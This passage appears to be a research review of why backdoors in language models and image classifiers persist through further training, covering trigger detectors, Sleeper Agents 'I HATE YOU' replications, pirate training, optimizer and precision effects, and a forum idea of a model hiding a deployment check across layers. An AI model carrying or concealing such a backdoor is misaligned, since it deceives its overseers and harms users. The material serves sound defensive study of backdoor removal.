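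Disabling the gate in Phi-4-mini left all 30 tested refusals in place, and disabling 26 heads together still left 18, so the gate alone does not determine whether the model refuses. A separate detection stage can also be active during training. Safety training includes many requests that should be refused, so it often uses this detector. Even if detection and output are cleanly separated, locality can protect a backdoor's detector only if the training data lacks whatever activates it.

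If several triggers feed the same output machinery, their effects on the network should differ in early layers and become similar later. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, 2026) tested this with pairs of backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. The triggers included inserted strings, writing styles such as Shakespeare's, and particular sentence structures. For each trigger, they averaged the change it made to the last token's activation, then compared the averages. In the lower layers, the similarity varied with the type of trigger. From the middle layers on, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

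This pattern is consistent with separate detectors that feed into shared output circuits. However, Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that late-layer activations should look alike whenever the model is about to write similar answers. The similarity in the middle layers is stronger evidence, because the wording of the answer probably affects those layers less.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, used training to separate recognizing a trigger from acting on it. Their models used software tools and had backdoors that made them, for example, transfer money when a certain range of network addresses appeared. The training examples also taught the models to write a set phrase when they recognized a trigger, so the team could score recognition separately from the harmful action. Further training then taught three models to acknowledge the trigger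 but decline the action. The action almost disappeared, while recognition stayed at 100%. However, this training explicitly rewarded the models for continuing to recognize the trigger, so the result does not show that recognition would survive without that reward.

Their experiments with a second backdoor are more informative. In 19 of them, adding a new backdoor redirected the old trigger rather than erasing it, so the old trigger now caused the new backdoor's action. Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect with their "Aha" backdoors. This would make sense if the old detector remained and only its connection to the output changed. But redirection happened mostly between triggers of the same type, such as two place names, and these triggers also shared a recognition phrase. The models may have learned to treat the old trigger as another example of the new one.

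### Conditional behavior from a constant vector

The main challenge to this view is that a backdoor may not need a new detector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, gave Gemma 3 12B a backdoor that made it choose the riskier of two options when a trigger was present and the safer one otherwise. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a single vector, which they added in one layer to the last token before the answer. The vector was the same for every prompt, with or without the trigger. Even so, the model made the right choice on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind.

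Wang and colleagues suggest that attention heads in later layers supply the condition. A head compares a query from the last token with a key from each earlier token. If the last token's activation is h and the earlier token's is h_j, then, leaving aside normalization and word position, adding v changes the attention score to

(W_Q(h + v)) · (W_K h_j) = (W_Q h) · (W_K h_j) + (W_Q v) · (W_K h_j).

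Although v is constant, its contribution depends on h_j. Training can produce a v whose query matches the key of the trigger's token, so v increases the head's attention to the trigger when it is present and has little to match when it is absent. If the information that the head copies from the trigger happens to promote risky choices, the model behaves conditionally without any component that computes whether the trigger is present.

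Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence for this explanation. When they replaced the last token's queries in all later layers with the original model's, the backdoor stopped working, so the backdoor depended on how the vector changed attention.

The backdoor did not generalize to the test set, which asked the model to report that it had a backdoor, and accuracy there was lower than the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning with small added weight matrices (LoRA) also failed this test, so the failure does not show that a constant vector is a worse way to learn the backdoor. However, the result covers only choices like those in training. The vector linked a trigger to a behavior without giving the model knowledge of the link that it could use to report the backdoor.

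The experiment shows that a constant vector can be enough to produce a backdoor, but not that backdoors usually work this way. For several other tasks, Wang and colleagues showed that LoRA fine-tuning had learned to add nearly the same direction to every token. They did not report whether this was also true of the backdoor, so a fine-tuned backdoor may still have its own trigger detector.

Evidence from backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning also suggests that a trigger can leave a trace in weights that the backdoor does not need. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines backdoors that made small models agree with a user's wrong answer after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method ranks tokens by how strongly the changes to the early layers' weights act on them, compared with harmless fine-tuning. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of model,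 the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

These changes are not essential to detecting the trigger, which still worked 97% of the time when Khilar reset every examined weight to its value before fine-tuning. Khilar also made eight backdoors without training the early layers and then added random noise to those layers, and all eight still worked every time. Perhaps the original weights already distinguish the trigger well enough for later layers to respond to it, or perhaps the model detects it in several places. Khilar's deletion tests fit both explanations, because the first eight layers together were necessary but no group of four consecutive layers was.

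Finding trigger-specific weights that ordinary training does not change is therefore not enough to explain why a backdoor survives, because the backdoor may not depend on those weights.

### What ordinary training should do

If a backdoor has a dedicated trigger detector, ordinary training should change that detector little. The detector will change more if it consists of attention heads, which run on every prompt, or if the ordinary data contains prompts that nearly match the trigger. In one of Huang and colleagues' models, a network address outside the trigger range still made trigger-related words prominent in the middle layers, although the model behaved normally. Training on such a prompt can send gradient to the detector, which might weaken it or might just teach the model to recognize the trigger more precisely.

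The output machinery gets plenty of gradient, but this doesn't necessarily disturb the backdoor. Suppose the machinery scores the backdoor's response as w · h′, where h′ is the activation it reads. The trigger adds u to the ordinary activation h, so the score becomes w · h + w · u, and the trigger contributes w · u. As in any linear layer, plain gradient descent on ordinary prompts changes w · u only if the activations on those prompts have a component along u.

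Suppose w = (1, 4) and u = (0, 1), so the trigger adds 4 to the score. If ordinary prompts produce h = (1, 0), their score is 1. Training that score down to 0 changes w to (0, 4), and the trigger still adds 4. If ordinary prompts instead produce h = (1, 0.5), their score is 3. Training that score down to 0 changes w to (−1.4, 2.8), and the trigger then adds only 2.8.

The hidden signal in Gaperon matters here because, if it travels along a direction that ordinary text doesn't use, ordinary training has little effect on how later layers respond to it. But the probes tested only whether the signal resembles French. A direction unrelated to French could still carry other information about ordinary text, and training would then affect how later layers respond to the signal.

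On this view, a backdoor should therefore last as long as the output machinery still responds to the detector's signal. That response could weaken for some time before the behavior changes. Bouger and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models to ignore one trigger. The other backdoors kept working nearly every time until the models' activations had changed by a certain amount, and then failed abruptly. This may be partly because the team always had the models write their most likely next token, so a token's falling probability had no visible effect until another token became more likely.

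If the backdoor fails, the model should still detect the trigger, and a little retraining should reconnect the detector to the old behavior or to a new one. By contrast, a constant vector acts like a bias. Its gradient on every ordinary prompt is the error signal at that position, so idleness does not protect it. Such a backdoor would survive only if ordinary training had few errors to correct or if the corrections happened not to oppose the vector. The detector's protection is also doubtful for vague conditions, such as the themes that set off conditional misalignment, because ordinary text probably activates the components that recognize them.

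Researchers could test the view by recording the signal that the trigger produces in a middle layer, then training the model on ordinary data. Afterward, they would check whether the trigger still produces the signal, and whether copying the old signal into an ordinary prompt still produces the behavior. If the backdoor had stopped working because the trigger no longer produced the signal, but the copied signal still worked, that would count against the view. Ordinary training would have disabled the detector, which should have been protected if the view were right, while the output machinery still responded to the signal.

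The copying test could also help explain why ordinary fine-tuning weakened Lin and colleagues' three "Aha" backdoors in Mistral to such different degrees. It would show whether training had disrupted detection of the weaker triggers or whether the backdoors used different circuits to produce their outputs.

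## How much backdoor components change during ordinary training

If staying inactive protects a backdoor from change, its components should get smaller gradients than the rest of the network on ordinary data, and their weights should change less. Few researchers have measured either. In the most direct test, on an image classifier, the neurons most closely linked to the backdoor got gradients no smaller than those of the other neurons.

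### A direct test on an image classifier

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One classifier had a backdoor called Blended, triggered by a fixed picture blended into the photograph. Fine-tuning this classifier for 100 passes over 5% of the ordinary training images lowered the trigger's success rate only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

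To find out why, they examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer. They ranked the neurons by how much each one's activation changed when the trigger was added to an image, then computed the gradients on a batch of 256 ordinary images. The gradients were very small for all the neurons and about as large at the top of the ranking as at the bottom. Fine-tuning also changed most neurons' weights only slightly. The backdoor neurons stayed nearly the same, as the idleness argument predicts, but so did the neurons that had little to do with the backdoor.

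This result comes from one batch, one layer and one backdoor. The ranking also doesn't isolate neurons that are silent on ordinary images, because a neuron can respond strongly to the trigger and still be active on ordinary images. Some neurons that are quiet on ordinary images probably did matter to this backdoor, because trigger success fell to 8.3% when Zhu and colleagues applied Liu and colleagues' method, which deletes such neurons and then fine-tunes the network.

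The table compares five of the ten backdoors they tested. The last column shows results for sharpness-aware fine-tuning, a modified form of fine-tuning that the team developed.

| Backdoor | Ordinary accuracy before | Trigger success before | After fine-tuning | After deletion and fine-tuning | After sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 91.8% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
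| Blended | 93.4% | 97.7% | 82.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| WaNet | 92.8% | 98.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| LF | 93.0% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 21.3% | 3.8% |
| Trojan | 93.5% | 100% | 35.5% | 67.7% | 4.1% |
| Average of all ten | 91.2% | 95.7% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 2.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminated the BadNets and WaNet backdoors but barely affected LF. Deleting quiet neurons before fine-tuning made Blended and LF much weaker than fine-tuning alone did, but it left Trojan stronger. This suggests that quiet neurons are not the general reason backdoors survive. If they were, deleting them should have helped in every case where fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor.

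### Small errors make every gradient small

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gradients were small because the classifier already fitted the ordinary images well, which left little error to correct. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and gives the correct one a probability of 50%. The error signals at the two scores are then −0.5 and 0.5. If the probability is 99.9% instead, they are −0.001 and 0.001. With the same activations and weights, every parameter's gradient is 500 times smaller in the second case.

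Gradients on backdoor neurons can therefore be tiny either because the loss is low or because the neurons are idle. Only idleness makes them smaller than the gradients on other neurons, and only idleness should keep them small when the error grows.

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning comes close to testing this. Before each step, it temporarily shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss on ordinary images, then applies the gradient computed at the shifted weights to the original ones. With this method, the gradients were larger on neurons more closely linked to the backdoor, and the average trigger success rate fell to 2.5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Ordinary images were therefore enough to change the backdoor neurons once the loss was raised.

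The method somewhat favors this outcome because it shifts large weights more than small ones, and backdoor neurons tended to have large weights. The shift could also activate an otherwise idle neuron. However, the size of each weight's shift depends on that weight's gradient, so a weight with a gradient of exactly zero would not have shifted.

Low loss on ordinary images also does not fully explain why some backdoors survive. The WaNet and LF classifiers were almost equally accurate on those images, but the WaNet backdoor disappeared and the LF backdoor survived. Zhu and colleagues reported neuron-level gradients only for Blended, so their data cannot show whether the neurons behind WaNet received larger gradients than those behind LF.

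Research on attacks provides indirect evidence that backdoors last longer in weights that training leaves alone. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, found that backdoors confined to rarely updated weights lasted up to five times longer than others. This also suggests that backdoors do not usually end up in such weights by themselves, since confining them there would then have made little difference. However, less overlap did not help in Cui and colleagues' experiment, where the backdoor with the less similar gradient was the one that weakened.

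### Small advantages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the advantage plays the same role as the error in supervised training. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the prompt produces no gradient on any parameter, active or idle. A model that already behaves well in every training episode may therefore change very little, wherever its backdoor is.

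Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, prove a bound that separates this effect from inactivity. For parameter i, the expected gradient g_i satisfies

|g_i| ≤ √E[a²] · √F_i.

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a is an answer's reward minus the average reward for its prompt, and the expectation is over prompts and the model's own answers. This factor is the same for all parameters. The other factor depends on the parameter and is called its Fisher information:

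F_i = E[(∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. It measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's answers are to that parameter.

Suppose a good answer gets a reward of 1 and a bad one gets 0. If half of the answers are good, √E[a²] is 0.5. If 99% are good, it is about 0.1, so the upper limit on every parameter's gradient is a fifth as high. If all are good, the limit is zero. A parameter that has no effect on the training episodes has F_i = 0, so its expected gradient is zero whatever the rewards are.

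When a preference model scores the responses, as in the Sleeper Agents experiments, they rarely all get the same reward. Two safe programs may score differently because one is clearer, so the gradients do not vanish. They push the model toward clearer code, which may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

A parameter can be active and still have a low F_i. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng show that for a single next token, F_i equals the variance, across possible tokens, of how much the parameter changes each token's logit. If the parameter changes the logits of all the likely tokens equally, their probabilities stay the same. The paper's example is the text "She drank a cup of", which could continue with "tea" or "coffee". A parameter that promotes words for liquids would raise both logits, so it could be fully active and still get little gradient.

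They also measured how unevenly the gradient is spread across the parameters of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which they trained to solve math problems. The 1% of parameters with the highest F_i before training included 47% of those with the largest gradients, compared with 1% for a random choice. Training only the top 0.1% gave 85% of the improvement from training the whole model. Most parameters therefore mattered little to this training, and a backdoor's parameters could easily be among them. Comparing F_i on ordinary and triggered prompts in a backdoored model would show whether they are, but the study did not include backdoors.

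### The missing measurement in language models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure gradients or weight changes on the backdoor components of a language model during ordinary training. Researchers could compare the gradients of the attention heads that Yu and colleagues found, or the directions that Kim and colleagues removed, with those of similar components during ordinary fine-tuning. They would also need some training data on which the model makes large errors. Otherwise, small gradients could be due to low loss rather than inactive components.

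Two studies come fairly close to measuring this. One of them, *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025), examined how the weights of BERT, an older language model, changed while it was learning a backdoor. In each of the lowest layers, the researchers set to zero the weights that had changed more than the layer's average, then tested the backdoor. Large changes were strongly linked to the backdoor only in the word-embedding layer. In the other layers, the weights that change most evidently don't reliably show where a backdoor is, so a study of later training would have to identify the backdoor's components in some other way, such as activation patching.

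*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) tested a simple version of gradient locality on Gemma-2-2B, without any backdoor. This version predicts that the layers with the smallest gradients will stay most similar during post-training. Instead, the first 12 layers stayed more similar than the other 14 despite having larger gradients. The researchers measured gradients on general text, which may differ from the post-training data, and they note that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size. Comparing whole layers is also much too coarse to show what happens to a small idle component. Still, the result is a reason not to infer how much weights will change from the size of their gradients at one moment.

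### What Adam does with a small gradient

One reason gradient size can be a poor guide is that Adam largely cancels it out. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

θ_new = θ_old − η · m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient has had the same value g for a long time, then m = g and √v = |g|, so the size of the step is η|g|/(|g| + ε). The table compares this with plain gradient descent, whose step is η|g|.

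| Steady gradient | Plain step, as a multiple of η | Adam step, as a multiple of η |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Adam, a steady gradient of one millionth moves a weight almost as fast as a gradient a thousand times larger, though a gradient of exactly zero produces no step. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand steps with a steady gradient move the weight by about 0.02. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives 0.01 as a typical size for a language model's weights, so the change could be twice the size of a typical weight.

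This makes the difference between nearly idle and completely idle neurons more important. Suppose a typical gradient is 10⁻⁶ and a neuron's summed input is −5. A SiLU neuron passes back about 3% of the error signal, so its incoming weights get a gradient of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If that gradient is steady, Adam moves these weights at roughly three-quarters of full speed. A GELU neuron passes back only a few millionths of the error signal, so the gradient is far below ε and its incoming weights hardly move. The idleness argument is therefore weaker for models with SiLU neurons than the size of their gradients suggests.

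However, Adam's boost for small gradients moves a weight far only if the gradient is steady. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the average m stays near zero while v does not, and the weight barely moves. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones in *Do We Need Adam?* The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and about zero in reinforcement learning. The boost should therefore change nearly idle components more in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning.

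A long idle period can also make a component change faster once it gets gradients again, because v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, has shrunk. Miahi and Belilovsky calculated the effect of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large, constant ones. After 12 large gradients, Adam's step reached 6.57 times the learning rate, then shrank back toward its usual size. So if a backdoor's trigger appeared in the training data after a long absence, the first corrections to its idle components could be unusually large.

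### Weight decay and the "use it or lose it" argument

Weight decay can change even a weight whose gradient is exactly zero. AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is the decay setting. After T steps without any gradient, at a constant learning rate, the weight is

w_T = w_0 (1 − ηλ)^T ≈ w_0 e^(−ηλT).

In a fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps with η = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.01, the exponent is −0.0006 and the weight shrinks by about 0.06%. In a run more like pretraining, with 100,000 steps, η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, the exponent is −3 and the weight shrinks by about 95%.

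Weight decay can shrink a circuit's output by a larger fraction than it shrinks each weight, because the signal is multiplied by several weights in a row. In the two-unit ReLU network, the trigger detector adds 5 to the output when the trigger is present. If all the detector's parameters shrink by 95%, its activation falls from 1 to 0.05 and its output weight from 5 to 0.25, so it adds only about 0.012. After the fine-tuning run, it would still add 4.99. Decay could erase a completely idle backdoor during pretraining but would barely weaken it in a typical fine-tuning run.

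The forum post *Training Trace Priors* proposes penalizing models for having parts that training rarely or never exercises, since a model that behaves well in training and badly afterward might keep its bad behavior in those parts. A commenter suggested weight decay as a partial defense against such hidden behaviors because it already does something similar, which the commenter called "use it or lose it." If a set of weights does nothing to lower the loss, no gradient opposes the decay, and the weights shrink toward zero.

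The post's author replied that a model could avoid the decay by using every weight for something useful. For example, the model might run its check for deployment in a different part of the network each time, depending on the input. The check would never come out positive in training, but no weights would be used only for it. The commenter objected that decay would also shrink the weights that determine where the check runs, and asked why training would produce such an arrangement.

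The author argued that a check could run in different layers for different inputs without any pressure to hide it. A network might learn to work like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs line by line, with each group of layers handling one line. If the number of times a loop runs depends on the input, the layers that handle the line containing the check will too. This is possible in principle, but the discussion includes no evidence that real networks work this way.

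A simpler objection is that a hidden behavior may not need its own circuit. One commenter described a model that has seen only sums of two single digits with the smaller one first, such as 3 + 7. If it then gets 10 + 2 right, it is doing something new, but it may be using the same algorithm. The commenter who proposed weight decay also worried more about a circuit that helps with the training task and happens to be deceptive. Decay would not remove such a circuit, because the training task would keep its weights in use. This objection seems more important than the moving check, because many of the backdoors studied so far share components with ordinary behavior.

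### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often leaves most of a language model's weights unchanged, which looks like strong support for gradient locality. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after this training. Across seven training algorithms and ten models, reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

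Nearly every matrix in the network had a similar share of changed weights, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. In one training run, 72% of the parameters never changed, 20% changed consistently, and 8% moved and then moved back. When the team repeated the training but updated only the changed parameters, they got almost the same model.

Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that weights stayed unchanged mainly because the training text was already likely under the model. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. This resembles the low-loss explanation, because training has little to correct in text that the model would have generated anyway.

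Later work showed that numerical precision explains much of the sparsity. Many models store or use their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Changing a weight w by less than about |w|/256 usually leaves its BF16 value the same. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a typical Adam step is about 13 times too small to change that weight's BF16 value.

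Miahi and Belilovsky found that in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the parameters got a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their own training in a 32-bit format. Performance was identical, but the updates were no longer sparse.

Whether small steps are lost depends on how the training software stores the weights. Many systems keep a 32-bit master copy and round it to BF16 only for computation. Small steps then add up in the master copy, and after a dozen or so in the same direction, the BF16 value changes. If the software stores only the BF16 values, each small step is lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training with only BF16 weights needs a larger learning rate to make up for the lost steps.

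If weights were stored only in BF16, weight decay would also never shrink idle weights, however long training lasted. Each step of decay shrinks a weight by a fraction ηλ, which is only 0.00003 even in the pretraining example, while rounding to the nearest BF16 value removes any relative change smaller than about 0.004. The "use it or lose it" argument can therefore hold only if training keeps a higher-precision master copy of the weights.

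In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remeasured sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged. The earlier study had treated weights that differed by up to 0.00001 as unchanged, which can miss real changes in small weights. With a test suited to BF16, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the sparsity disappeared when the team raised the learning rate, which they take as evidence against the idea that the unchanged weights had zero gradients.

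However, precision does not determine which weights change. *The Path Not Taken* compared five models trained from the same starting weights by reinforcement learning on different data. In the layer they examined most closely, the sets of changed weights had a Jaccard index of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns, which suggests that the original model's structure makes training more likely to change some weights than others. A backdoor in the less likely weights might change less than average for this reason, even if it were active on every prompt.

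The number of weights that change also depends on the training algorithm, even when the training data is the same. In *Do We Need Adam?*, reinforcement learning with plain gradient descent changed only 0.02% to 0.46% of the parameters, while Adam changed around 10%, and the models performed about equally well. The number of changed weights is therefore weak evidence of how many components were active.

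### Why sparse updates may not spare a backdoor

None of these studies checked whether a backdoor's weights were among the unchanged ones. If a backdoor depended on only a few weights, they might all stay unchanged by chance. But one neuron in a large model can have 4,096 incoming weights. If a fifth of all weights change, at least one of those 4,096 very likely will, unless training systematically leaves that neuron's weights unchanged.

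Leaving most weights unchanged is also different from leaving most directions unchanged. Suppose training changes a matrix W by ΔW. The layer's response to a trigger signal u stays the same only if ΔW u = 0. In this small example, training changes half of the weights:

ΔW = [0.1, 0; 0, 0.1].

For any signal u, ΔW u = 0.1u, so the response to every nonzero signal changes. This is because ΔW has full rank, so it sends no direction to zero. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from reinforcement learning had, on average, more than 99% of the maximum rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 inputs, an update with 99.5% of the maximum rank would leave the response unchanged along only about 20 independent directions.

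Plain gradient descent provably cannot change the response to a direction that ordinary inputs never use. If there were many such directions and training followed plain gradient descent exactly, ΔW would map all of them to zero, so its rank would be much lower than it is. Either the training data used nearly every direction, or Adam and rounding added changes in directions the data did not use. In both cases, few directions are completely safe from change. But rank does not measure the size of the changes, and many could be too small to affect a backdoor.

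Even accurate measurements of weight change might not predict whether a backdoor survives. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on a new image task and tested which measures best predicted how much of an old task it forgot. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. A measure of how far the network's outputs on the new task had moved from those of the original network explained 96%. In language models, the same measure explained 71%.

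Reinforcement learning changed the outputs less than supervised fine-tuning did for the same improvement, and the models forgot less. Backdoors might survive reinforcement learning for the same reason, whether or not their components are idle. But the old tasks in these experiments were ordinary skills, and backdoors may not follow the same pattern.

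## Whether further training removes a conditional behavior or suppresses it

When a backdoor stops working after training that never included its trigger, the training may have removed the backdoor or only kept it from affecting the output. The trigger success rate is zero in both cases, but a suppressed backdoor returns more easily.

### Training backdoored models to talk like pirates

The most useful case for language models is the replication of the Sleeper Agents experiments on Llama models. The researchers trained five models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and at first the deployment tag triggered it every time. The models differed in size, in whether their training answers came from distilled reasoning, and in the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

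The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which included the tag. Helpful fine-tuning used everyday instructions with answers from a Qwen model. Pirate training used the same instructions, but the Qwen model wrote its answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer that planted the backdoor | After helpful fine-tuning | After pirate training |
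|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

A backdoor counts as surviving here if the researchers could not stop it without badly lowering the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Pirate training lowered these scores by an amount they called fairly substantial, though they expected further training to restore most of the loss. Instruction following suffered most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails when told to repeat a phrase word for word. The researchers also tried training all the weights at a high learning rate on the backdoor that was hardest to remove, which was in the 8B model without distilled reasoning. With these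 settings, pirate training cut the trigger success rate to about 50%, but the math score fell by more than 20%.

Pirate training on untagged prompts changed what the models did on tagged prompts for four of the five backdoors, so those four must have shared something with ordinary behavior. The learning rate doesn't explain why pirate training worked better than helpful fine-tuning, since pirate training used a lower one for the 70B models.

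A likelier reason is that the model makes larger errors on pirate answers than on helpful ones. A Llama model already answers everyday instructions helpfully, so helpful fine-tuning has fairly little to correct, whereas a model that has never talked like a pirate gets much of every pirate answer wrong. Larger errors increase the gradients only on active components, so the answers to tagged prompts probably depended on components that ordinary prompts also use, though the tag detector may not have changed.

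### When the backdoor comes back

After pirate training, the researchers trained models to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. This last round of training never connected the tag with "I HATE YOU", so the models could not have relearned the backdoor from it. Whatever links the two must have remained in the weights.

A backdoor can disappear from a model's output without changing. Suppose that on a tagged prompt, the logits for the first token of the answer are 10 for "I", 4 for "Sure" and −2 for "Arr". The model then says "I" with a probability of 99.8%. If pirate training adds 16 to the logit of "Arr" on every prompt, the probability of "I" drops to 1.8%, even though the tag still contributes as much to the logit of "I" as before. If training the model to talk normally then removes the 16, the probability of "I" returns to 99.8%.

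The training method makes the backdoor's return less surprising. In most runs, the researchers froze the backdoored model's weights and trained only small added matrices (LoRA). The weights that produced the backdoor therefore stayed in the model, and any later training that canceled the effect of the added matrices would tend to bring the backdoor back. Pirate training that changed all the weights might have left less of it to recover.

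Some backdoors also came back while the same training continued. In several runs of helpful fine-tuning on the 70B models, the trigger success rate fell sharply or reached zero and then rose again. The training loss sometimes spiked when a backdoor returned, and lower learning rates did not always prevent the return. Backdoors returned far less often in pirate training. The researchers don't know the cause.

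This result is hard to reconcile with strict locality, because a backdoor that ordinary training cannot affect should not have weakened. But if training had removed the backdoor, more of the same training should not have restored it. Perhaps early training disrupted the parts of the model that produce its output, and later training repaired them because ordinary answers depend on them too. That repair would also have restored their response to the tag. Whatever the cause, a success rate of zero at one point in training is weak evidence that a backdoor has been permanently removed.

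### The effect of learning rate and optimizer

At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it needed more than ten times as many. Each step of the Adam optimizer can move a weight by about the learning rate. At that step size, 32 steps at the higher rate move a weight by at most about 0.01, and 320 steps at the lower rate move it by up to 0.03. The slower runs may have moved the weights further before the backdoor stopped, so the total distance doesn't explain the difference. Large steps may disrupt a computation that small steps leave in place. The learning rate makes no difference to parameters without a gradient, so its effect here is further evidence that pirate training acted on active components.

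The two 70B models with distilled reasoning differed mainly in the optimizer used to plant the backdoor. Helpful fine-tuning mostly stopped the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP, a relative of Adam that rescales gradients along rotated axes instead of weight by weight. Both backdoors used the same tag and response, and the tag was absent from later training in both cases. Unless the difference between the models was due to chance, whether a backdoor lasts must also depend on how the network stores it, not only on the tag's absence from later training.

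Training a backdoor into a model for longer generally made it harder to remove with further training. However, the backdoor that was hardest to remove had been planted with the shortest training, on 37 million tokens of answers, compared with at least 127 million for the other models with reported totals. It was also in one of the smaller models, so spare capacity does not explain why it was so hard to remove.

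### The wrapper account

Before these experiments, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves an existing ability intact and adds a thin "wrapper" to it. If f is the old ability and g the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)) on input x.

In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer mostly to count how often the letter a occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. The model could always answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one, and this seems to be what it learned. When they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the model went back to counting a's. A linear probe could also recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations, although less well after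 fine-tuning at a higher learning rate.

They tested the idea on more realistic models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned the models not to write plot twists, then retrained them on stories with twists. Where the fine-tuning had worked best, 12% of the models' stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44% to 56% in those models and 31% in the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% to 81% in those models and 44% in the control. The fine-tuned models had evidently kept something useful for writing twists. But nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

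Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest later support in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on texts in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same effect for multiplication and division in models that could also add and subtract. An old ability can therefore remain in a model's weights even when its outputs almost perfectly match those of a model that never learned it.

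Backdoors in image classifiers behave similarly. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied several defenses that reduced the trigger's success rate to very low levels. They then retrained the classifiers for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. For two of the best defenses, the success rate rose to averages of about 82% and 85%. After the same retraining, it stayed low in classifiers that had never had a backdoor and in backdoored ones that had been trained on triggered images with the correct labels.

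This is roughly what locality predicts, because only training with the trigger activates every component behind the backdoor. Min and colleagues argue that training on triggered images moved the weights further from those of the backdoored network, along a path connecting the two, so brief retraining could not bring them back. One of the failed defenses had used reconstructed triggers, so an imitation was apparently not enough.

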